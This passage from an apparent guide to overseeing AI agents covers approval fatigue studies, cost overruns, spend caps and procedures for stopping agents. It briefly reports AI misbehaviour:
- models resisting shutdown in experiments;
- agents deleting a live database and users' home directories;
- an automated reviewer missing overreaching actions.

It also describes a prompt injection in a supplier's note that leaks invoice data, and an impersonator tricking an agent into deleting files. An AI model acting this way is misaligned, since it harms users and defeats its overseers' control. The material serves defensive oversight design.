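| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it may be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half the actions they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees one bad refund a month will probably be less alert than the volunteers were.

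One of the study's scenarios shows why an approver may need more than the details of a single action. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks for permission to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient and file name both look right, so the approver could see the problem only if the request described the file's contents. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the two fullest displays did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

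A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. With the final design, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a reason to put the payment and the account number at the top of a request, before any description of the agent's process.

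### Sixty requests an hour

To work out how many reviewers it needs, an organisation can multiply the number of requests per hour by the minutes per review and divide by 60. Sixty requests an hour at two minutes each make 120 minutes of work, which takes up all of two reviewers' time and leaves none for breaks or interruptions.

If 66 requests arrive each hour, the backlog grows by six an hour. After eight hours, 48 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 48 minutes. Delays start well before the reviewers are fully occupied, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard formula for two reviewers gives an average wait of 2u² / (1 − u²) minutes, where u is the share of their time spent reviewing. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times average two minutes but vary widely.

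| Requests per hour | Share of reviewers' time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.7 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 3.6 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 8.5 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 18.5 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The association won't normally come near these figures, since its tenant agent pays about seven refunds a day. But if the boiler fails one evening, sixty tenants an hour may claim compensation, and two clerks are unlikely to be on duty.

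Reviewers under this pressure can clear the queue by spending less time on each request, or even faster by choosing "always allow". If the two clerks with 48 requests waiting spend 20 seconds on each instead of two minutes, they can clear 360 an hour and finish the backlog in about ten minutes. On a dashboard that shows only waiting times, this would look like an improvement.

It would be better to group the boiler claims. The clerk would see one request to pay €40 to each household in the affected building, with the total at the top and the list attached. Some usage data suggest that people look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, a user may reject a sound plan just because they prefer a different one.

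### How carefully people review

Approval fatigue and automation bias can both make a reviewer less useful. With approval fatigue, people stop paying close attention after many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect the first request a person reviews.

An approval rate of 97% could reflect either problem, or an agent that nearly always does what its users want. To investigate, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission request. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

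They refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and people might be more careful with their own company's database. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within the same artificial set-up, so the set-up alone doesn't explain it.

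People who don't write software do better in some conditions, but still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

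| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The study doesn't establish why they approved more than the others did. Yan assigned some participants to the standing rules without randomisation, and after correction for multiple comparisons only the difference from the group that approved every action remained reliable. Unrequested actions can also be welcome. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm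 the flight, which many travellers would be glad of.

Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. A clerk who has only approved refunds for two years may no longer remember how the association's charges work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and designing the work so that they keep their skills. The association could have its clerks process one day's refunds each month without the agent.

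### Standing permission

Standing permission is approval given in advance for a class of actions. Users can grant it after careful thought or just to stop the requests, usually by pressing the same button. Slack's *Governance and trust* advises developers to require confirmation for every new capability at first, then remove that requirement as the user chooses "Always allow". This assumes that people choose this option because they have come to trust the agent.

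Usage data suggest that many users let agents act without approval for convenience. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and their files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, and some accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the approval requests were uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

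A standing permission can therefore cover much more than the action that prompted it. If a clerk chooses "always allow" for the €35 key refund, the software may treat this as permission for every refund up to €200. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent may do.

How long an approval lasts also matters. In Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA presents as a case study, approval to edit files ends with the session, but approval to run a shell command is permanent for the project or command. That seems the wrong way round, since a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly reduces this risk by requiring fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

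The association should treat a standing permission as a change to the agent's register entry. It would need the owner's name, a maximum amount, the conditions and an end date. A clerk with a long queue shouldn't be able to grant one with a single click.

### What override rates and response times can show

IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight with two measures. The override rate is how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The response time is how long people take to review them, and a short time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias.

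A low override rate is ambiguous because it combines the quality of the agent with the attention of the reviewer. If p is the share of requests that are wrong, d is the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and the reviewer never rejects a correct request, the override rate is p × d. Two very different situations can give the same result:

| Per 1,000 requests | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
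|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 20 | 180 |
| Wrong requests rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong requests approved | 2 | 162 |

Response times give limited evidence of whether a clerk has read a request. The good request above takes about half a minute to read, so a clerk who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it in full. But a long response time doesn't show that the clerk read it, because they may have left it open during lunch. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. If one clerk rejects 6% of requests and the other four reject 1%, the association should check the requests before it corrects the clerk, because that clerk may be the only one reading them.

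Seeded test requests measure d directly. The harness occasionally shows a clerk a refund request with a known error, such as a refund for a charge that never happened, and discards the clerk's answer so that no money can move. Anthropic's experiment used the same principle. If the association sends each reviewer in the table 20 tests, the careful one should reject about 18 and the inattentive one about 2.

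Twenty tests in three months is a lot for a small organisation. If the clerks see a dozen held refunds a week, the tests would make up more than a tenth of all their requests, and the clerks would learn to look out for them. Five tests would be more realistic, and would be enough to tell a reviewer who catches nearly everything from one who catches almost nothing. The clerks should know that tests happen. The association should also count how many correct refunds they refuse, because the easiest way to pass every test is to reject anything odd.

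### Fewer approvals, and who decided

These results are a good reason to replace many approvals with other controls. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers already do much of their oversight outside approvals, by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

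Limits are the most dependable of these controls. A daily maximum of €400 applies as strictly to the fiftieth refund as to the first, and it works without anyone on duty.

Sampling means checking some actions afterwards. If one refund in ten is wrong, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If one in fifty is wrong, the chance is only 18%. Sampling is therefore better at finding a pattern than a single mistake, and only after the money has gone. But it can also cover the tenant agent's refusals, which clerks never see through approvals because there is no payment to hold. A monthly sample of refusals could show whether the agent treats tenants who write in poor Dutch differently.

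Automated review uses a separate model to judge each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. In an early evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says this system shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

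OpenAI offers a similar system for its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that takes the user's place in approving or denying actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment.

The main objection to these controls is that no person makes the decision. If a tenant asks why the association sent her €180 to a stranger, answering that the reviewing model allowed it doesn't hold anyone accountable. The reasons for the decision may also be hard to recover. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent permission requests and automated reviewers with little transparency or control.

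The objection can be met for limits. If Ilse Brandt, the head of tenant services, decides that refunds of double charges up to €50 don't need a clerk's approval, she can explain that decision and change it. She is more accountable for those refunds than a clerk who approved 400 of them in a day without reading them. But she has to know what she is accepting, including roughly how many wrong payments to expect.

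The objection is stronger for the €180 refund. No general rule covered the combination of this tenant's arrears and a bank account changed two days ago, and a reviewing model can't be asked to apologise to her. Similarly, one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated review for all his own code but checks each action himself when the work affects other teams.

The association can do the same and reserve its clerks for the few decisions that depend on one person's circumstances. For every refund, the activity log should then record either the clerk who approved it or the limit that allowed it, along with the name of the person who set that limit. If a model reviewed the payment, the log should also record the model's version and who decided to rely on it.

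## What do agents cost, and how can a runaway bill be seen in time?

If a clerk costs the housing association €30 an hour, a two-minute review of a refund costs €1. The model's work on the same refund may cost ten cents. The supplier's bill shows only the ten cents, so a board that looks only at the bill will miss most of the cost. The model's share of the cost can be far larger when an agent runs for hours without review.

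### What the money pays for

Most model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, though the count varies by language. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include reasoning that the user may never see. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

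An agent has other costs too:

- Tools: Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and a payment service may charge a fee for each refund.
- Computing: Anthropic's hosted agents cost 8 cents per hour of running time, which excludes time spent waiting for a person.
- Sub-agents: each one has its own instructions and history to read. Anthropic estimates that teams of coding agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when every member plans its work first.
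- Staff time: people review the agent's work, repair its mistakes and answer the complaints.

### Why long tasks cost more than they seem

A model has no memory of the previous step, so the harness sends it the whole history each time. Suppose each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over n steps, it reads 2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens. That is 110,000 tokens for 10 steps and 10.1 million for 100 steps, about 92 times as many.

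Caching makes this much cheaper because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the agent sends it again. For Fable 5.2, reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The table assumes that storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, which is Anthropic's usual rate for five minutes of storage.

| How the agent does 100 steps | Tokens read | Cost of reading |
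|---|---|---|
| One task, no caching | 10.1 million | $80.80 |
| One task, with caching | 10.1 million | $3.98 |
| A 5,000-token summary replaces the history every 25 steps, no caching | 3.1 million | $25.08 |
| Five separate tasks of 20 steps, no caching | 2.1 million | $16.80 |

Once caching works, summaries save less than another dollar, and they may leave out something the agent needs later. Splitting the work is safer if its parts are unrelated.

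Caching fails when the agent pauses too long. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that stored text expires after five minutes by default on a pay-per-use account. The briefing agent checks a planning website every ten minutes, so by default the stored text expires between checks. If each check includes a history of 150,000 tokens, 144 checks a day cost about $173 at the full input price, even if no new notice appears. An ordinary program could check the page for almost nothing and start the agent only when something has changed.

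Studies differ on which tokens cost the most. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading stored text was the largest cost at every stage of a programming task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran another model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal notes that the split depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache, so the association should check its own bill before deciding what to cut.

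The same task can also cost very different amounts from one run to the next, and users pay even when a run fails. Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 programming problems, four times each. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy was highest at intermediate costs. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

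A trial run predicts an agent's costs better than asking the agent for an estimate. The models' forecasts of their own token use were usually too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual figures (0.39 at best). Smékal found that one run costing eleven cents reduced the typical error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36%, though the budget still had to be 1.9 times the forecast to be sufficient in 90% of cases. These figures are rough because they come from only five tasks and one model, but a trial costs so little that the association should run one before it gives an agent 500 similar jobs.

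### Tracing the bill to an agent, an owner and a task

A provider usually identifies a customer's software by an API key, a credential that the software sends with each request. If the association's three agents share a key, the bill might show only a total of €310 for November. If each agent has its own key, the bill could show €190 for the briefing agent, €85 for the tenant agent and €35 for the website agent. The register then links each amount to an owner.

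Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes how customers can break down token use by key, model and workspace (a separate area of the account). Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* recommends giving each team its own workspace with its own cap, because applications in the same workspace share its limits. Anthropic's default workspace can't have a spend limit, so a small organisation that never creates another can cap only its whole account.

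The key doesn't show which task caused the cost. To trace that, the activity log has to record the tokens used at each step, including by sub-agents, under the task's trace identifier. Software can then multiply the token counts by the list prices to estimate each task's cost. The estimate won't match the invoice exactly if the association has a discount, so somebody should compare the two every month.

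Flat subscriptions also hide the cost. The software developer Willison (2026) estimates that he uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of two providers, and pays each $100. On Anthropic's team plans, use within an employee's allowance isn't metered in dollars. If an agent runs on an employee's subscription, it may look free until it exceeds the allowance, the provider changes the plan or the employee leaves.

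### Alerts, soft limits and hard caps

These three controls differ in what happens when spending reaches the chosen amount:

| Control | What happens | Example for the website agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Somebody gets a message and the agent continues | Email the owner at €150 |
| Soft limit | Work can continue, but on different terms | At €250, switch to a cheaper model until the owner agrees to more spending |
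| Hard cap | The provider refuses further requests | No more model use this month after €300 |

Providers don't always use these words the same way. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation that called a project's monthly budget a soft threshold and said requests would continue after the project passed it. The budget was therefore an alert. OpenAI introduced hard limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Three days earlier, a user ran up about $453 in a single day, as described in another forum post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. The user's July bill came to $812.47, although they had set a limit of $600.

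Even a hard cap takes effect late. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can slightly exceed the cap before it is enforced. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the delay is about ten minutes and that users pay for what they spend during it. Google Cloud lets requests already in progress finish after the cap is reached. Its *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that if somebody lifts the cap by hand, it won't apply again that month unless they also raise the amount. Somebody who lifts the cap in a hurry on a Saturday could therefore leave the association without one until the new year.

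To see how much delay matters, suppose the website agent has a budget of €300 for December, or about €0.40 an hour if spent evenly. At 18.00 on Friday 4 December, when it has spent €40, it gets stuck in a loop that costs €30 an hour. Its burn rate, the ratio of its spending to the even pace, is about 74. If the loop continues, the remaining €260 will run out at 02.40 on Saturday.

| What stops the loop | When | Cost of the loop |
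|---|---|---|
| Software that checks the past 15 minutes of spending, using data five minutes old | Friday, 18.20 | €10 |
| Hard cap of €300 with a ten-minute delay | Saturday, 02.50 | €265 |
| A cost report that arrives a day later | Saturday, 18.00 | €720 |
| The owner reads the budget alert after the weekend | Monday, 09.00 | €1,890 |
| The monthly bill | 1 January, 09.00 | €19,890 |

The check in the first row works only if the software can pause the agent or phone somebody. If it only sends an email on Friday evening, the loop will cost as much as in the fourth row. The threshold also has to be higher than the agent's spending in a normal busy hour, or the owner will soon ignore the warnings. Anthropic's usage data typically appears within five minutes, which is quick enough for this check, but its older cost report gives only daily totals. Google Cloud's actual costs can take more than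 24 hours to appear.

Some loops are much faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company, Mandiant. A financial firm's accounting agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. At that rate, a ten-minute delay costs more than $8,000.

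A limit on each task can act sooner because the harness counts the tokens and can check the total before every step. The limit has to include spending by sub-agents. Vaughan (2026) summarises a catalogue of 63 overruns, in which one recurring fault was that each sub-agent could spend the parent's full budget. A €2 limit on a task with three sub-agents would then allow €8 of spending. A limit can also stop an agent partway through its work, so the owner has to plan for that.

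A prepaid balance is a weaker limit on spending if it refills automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on an agent's coding over one weekend. His account refilled $1,000 at a time without requiring his confirmation, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. Many of his staff had spending limits and had to ask for more, but he had no such limit.

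### Company budgets that ran out

The best-known overrun, at Uber, involved useful work as well as waste. Fortune (2026) reported that the company spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI. Willison finds this unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Uber has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as it confirmed for Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer with two tools can therefore still spend up to $36,000 a year.

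Finance departments were used to forecasting costs from a fixed price per employee. PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* (2026) argues that charging by the token made those forecasts unreliable, since one new feature or a badly written instruction can suddenly raise the bill.

Average costs don't show the risk of a runaway bill well. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in large companies at $150 to $250 per developer per month. But *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites research by the payments company Ramp in which the heaviest adopters spent about $7,500 per employee per month. One employee elsewhere spent more than $150,000 in a month.

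Futurism's *Unfortunate Company Accidentally Blows Half a Billion Dollars on Claude* repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company spent $500 million in one month because it had set no limits for its employees. This figure deserves caution because the only source is an AI consultant.

Smaller overruns seem to be common. In Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), a survey of people who manage technology spending, 97% said an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity. That could include a task that cost €3 instead of €2. More worrying, 36% reported a material effect on budgets or operations. Only 32% had software that automatically stops an agent from repeating itself. Cognizant sells AI services to companies like those surveyed, so it benefits if they worry about overruns.

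### Cost per accepted result

Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the company's growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. A small deployer can at least count how many of an agent's results people accepted.

Suppose the association tries two coding agents on 100 small website repairs each. A technician who costs €36 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result and discards the wrong ones.

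| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools, per task | €0.50 | €3.00 |
| Checking, per task | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| Total for 100 tasks | €650 | €900 |
| Results accepted | 40 | 75 |
| Cost per accepted result | €16.25 | €12.00 |

The supplier charges six times as much per task for agent B as for agent A, but once staff time is included, each usable repair from agent A costs about a third more. Without staff time, a usable repair would cost €1.25 from agent A and €4.00 from agent B. If the technician also spends half an hour on each repair that an agent got wrong, completing all 100 repairs costs €1,730 with agent A and €1,350 with agent B.

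Published figures show a similar trade-off. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, Anthropic reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5, whose input and output tokens cost half as much. If the two models used the same number of tokens, the model cost per accepted project would be roughly equal. But a client would have to reject 3.7 projects from Opus 5.5 for each one accepted, compared with 1.4 from Fable 5.2. For easy work that both models nearly always get right, Opus 5.5 should be the better choice because it is cheaper.

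Somebody must check a result before it counts as accepted. Any agent would look cheap if a clerk approved everything it produced. A mistake found three months later should still count against the agent that made it.

### What a rise in spending can mean

The bill can also show a change in what an agent is doing. A sudden rise may come from a loop, misuse or a useful surge in work, so the owner needs other figures to compare it with. For the tenant agent, it helps to know how many requests it completed and how much of the spending appears in its own activity log.

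| Day | Provider's charge | Charge explained by the log | Requests completed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Tuesday | €4 | €4 | 40 | Normal work |
| The boiler fails | €26 | €26 | 250 | Useful surge |
| A lookup keeps failing | €26 | €26 | 38 | Loop |
| The log explains only part of the bill | €26 | €4 | 40 | Somebody else is using the key |

The bill is the same on each of the last three days, but only the boiler failure justifies a higher budget. The number of calls alone would not reliably show whether the spending was justified. In *GPT-5.6*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a coding session that made about 25,000 calls and produced nothing. The same user's larger jobs earlier that month had made more calls and finished normally.

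Spending can also surge because of pointless work, without any technical fault. Amazon closed a leaderboard of employees' AI use after finding that some had set agents to do useless tasks to improve their scores, according to a Financial Times report cited by Futurism. A fall in spending is also worth checking, because staff may have moved their work to an unregistered agent on a personal subscription.

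Often nobody can make these comparisons. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. At the association, the treasurer could notice the extra €22 but might not know about the boiler. Sending the figures to the agent's owner as well would solve this at no cost.

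A low bill does not mean that an agent is safe. Deleting PocketOS's live database took a single request. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a few cases in which GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted a user's home directory, the folder that normally holds all of their files. A command to do that uses very few tokens. The tenant agent could pay forty wrong refunds for about €4 in model costs, and the supplier's bill would show only the €4.

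## Can someone stop an agent, and what happens when they do?

Ilse Brandt, the head of tenant services, notices the forty wrong refunds and presses a button marked "stop". The button might pause the tenant agent until she restarts it, cancel the refund it is working on, or take away its access to the payment service. None of these would recover the money already refunded. She should know what the button does before she needs it.

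### What "stop" can mean

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness saves the task and passes on no further tool calls | Credentials, schedules and jobs that other systems have accepted |
| Cancel one task | Ends a single piece of work | The agent's other tasks |
| Disable the schedule or trigger | Prevents new runs | The run in progress |
| Revoke credentials | Makes a system refuse the agent | Programs that are already running |
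| Stop sub-agents | Ends work the agent handed on | Anything the sub-agents started in turn |
| Isolate the machine | Cuts its network connections | Programs on that machine, and work on other machines |
| Undo completed actions | Restores a page or a record | The agent, which may do the same thing again |

The smallest control that works is usually the best. Brandt could revoke only the tenant agent's payment credential, and the agent would still answer questions about rubbish collection. This is possible only if the agent has its own credential. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly suggests giving each agent workload an identity so that IT staff can revoke its access separately.

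Revoking an agent's access also doesn't remove the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that revocation ends an active session, but the agent's registration and its trusted links to other systems may survive. An attacker who has taken over the agent could use them later. The association should therefore revoke access when it expects to restart an agent, and remove the agent's identity when it has retired the agent or thinks somebody has compromised it.

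### What survives when only the process ends

On a Tuesday at 10.40, the website agent starts to update the emergency phone number on the association's 900 web pages. The IT technician has approved the job after looking at three pages. The agent then picks up an old number from a newsletter and puts it on 30 pages a minute. At 10.58 the technician ends the agent's process, the program that runs its loop, and it disappears from the server's list of running programs. Several things continue without it:

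- The hosting company has already accepted the next 150 page changes and works through them for five more minutes.
- Two sub-agents on the supplier's servers are still editing the German pages.
- A script that the agent started is still running on the server.
- The server restarts crashed programs automatically, and a timer will start the agent again at noon.
- The agent's access token is valid until 11.30. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, and don't ask the issuer whether somebody has revoked it.

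Ending an agent's process can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where somebody can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use and the power supply. Stopping the agent at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished elsewhere. Even cutting the power does not undo what the agent has already done in other systems, and it may corrupt the logs. The association controls its own server and most of the tool access, and other companies control the rest.

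### A full stop, in order

Lu's procedure for a "coordinated shutdown" was written for tests of AI systems, but most of it suits a deployed agent too. Adapted to the website agent, it could run like this:

1. The technician pauses the agent at the harness. The process is still running, so nothing that reacts to its disappearance starts.
2. The technician disables the noon timer, the automatic restart and anything set to run when the agent's signal stops.
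3. The technician revokes the agent's code token and server login, along with any refresh tokens and the tokens its sub-agents hold.
4. The technician stops the sub-agents, which the parent identifiers in the activity log help to find, and cancels the queue at the hosting company.
5. After copying the agent's memory and logs, the technician ends its process and the script.
6. If pages are still changing, the technician isolates the server. This takes the website offline, so it comes late.
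7. The technician checks with every affected system that the work has stopped.
8. The technician restores the pages that the agent changed, without removing a colleague's correct edits from the same morning.

The order should change if one kind of damage is much worse than the rest. If tenants' records were disappearing, the technician should first cut off access to the database. Lu likewise advises that in urgent cases, checking should wait until after the shutdown.

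The third step is easier when credentials are linked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an architecture in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. A password that the agent copied from a settings file isn't derived from another credential, so somebody has to change it. If the association hasn't replaced the database password that the website agent could read, changing it will also stop tenants from seeing their rent balance until the website has the new password.

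The fourth step depends on good records. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The parent identifiers help only with sub-agents that the harness recorded. According to Lu, if the records are incomplete, the shutdown may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

### Six hundred actions

The number of actions an agent takes before a stop works can be estimated with a simple formula:

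exposure = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until somebody notices. Decision time is how long people then take to order the stop, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every affected system. In the example, a tenant rings at 10.52, 12 minutes after the first wrong action, to say that the emergency number doesn't work. The technician reaches the managing director, who agrees to the stop at 10.58. With a full stop instead of a killed process, the last change would happen at 11.00. The total would be 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 minutes, and at 30 actions a minute the agent would change 600 pages.

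| What the association changes | Minutes | Pages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 + 6 + 2 | 600 |
| The technician may pause an agent without asking | 12 + 1 + 2 | 450 |
| Software tests the new number and raises an alarm | 2 + 6 + 2 | 300 |
| Both of these | 2 + 1 + 2 | 150 |
| The agent may change only 5 pages a minute | 12 + 6 + 2 | 100 |

A faster stop button would save at most two of the twenty minutes. Detection often takes longest, and in the Medicare case it took OpenAI about 54 days. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a stop control for agents in November, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part was knowing in time which agent to stop.

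The action rate has to include sub-agents. If the website agent and four sub-agents each made 30 changes a minute, the same twenty minutes would allow 3,000 changes. The formula also doesn't measure how much harm each action does. PocketOS lost its live database to a single request, so no realistic stop would have been quick enough.

### What the control has to show

A person about to stop an agent needs to know what else will stop, and afterwards whether it worked. At 10.59, with the stop under way, the website agent's control could show this:

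| Question | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Pause: any manager or the technician on duty. Revoke or isolate: the technician |
| What will it halt? | The agent, two sub-agents, one script, 150 queued changes and the noon run |
| What will be left half done? | About 570 pages have the new number and 330 have the old one |
| Have the affected systems confirmed the stop? | Code store: yes, 10.59. Hosting company: no answer yet |
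| Who may restart it? | The agent's owner, after the technician has checked it |

The fourth answer has to come from the hosting company's system, because the harness can confirm only that it sent the order. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard may suggest a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Until every system has responded, the status should be "stopping", not "paused".

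Authorizing many people to pause an agent shortens the time it takes to decide on a pause. A technician on night duty could pause the tenant agent without knowing about the boiler. If the refunds turn out to be correct, the tenants get their money a few hours late.

When a supplier runs the agent, the contract should specify whether the supplier or the customer may stop it, and give a phone number that someone answers at night and on weekends.

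### A stop that works without the agent's help

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, and usually it will. But the model processes that message like any other text and may misread it, or the agent may be waiting for a slow tool and not receive it for ten minutes. Researchers have also found in experiments that some models resist being shut down. The stop therefore has to act on the software around the model. Perez points out that people can halt that software or close its accounts whatever the model produces.

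Like the activity log, the stop control should be somewhere the agent has no credentials for.

An agent can also stop when the wrong person tells it to. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The stop control therefore has to verify who is giving the order, and that check shouldn't be left to the agent.

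### When an abrupt stop does harm

Perez compares agents to chemical plants, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled wind-down, and the tenant agent needs both kinds of stop. If somebody halts it after the payment service has paid a refund but before the agent has recorded the payment, a clerk may pay the tenant again the next morning. A button marked "finish this step, then stop" avoids that, but people need the immediate stop when the step itself is the problem.

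Other people may also depend on the agent. Chan and colleagues note that stopping an agent may be difficult if it would cause cascading failures. If a service has to continue, Lu advises having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. At the association, the replacement could be two clerks and a phone line, provided the clerks keep practicing monthly without the agent.

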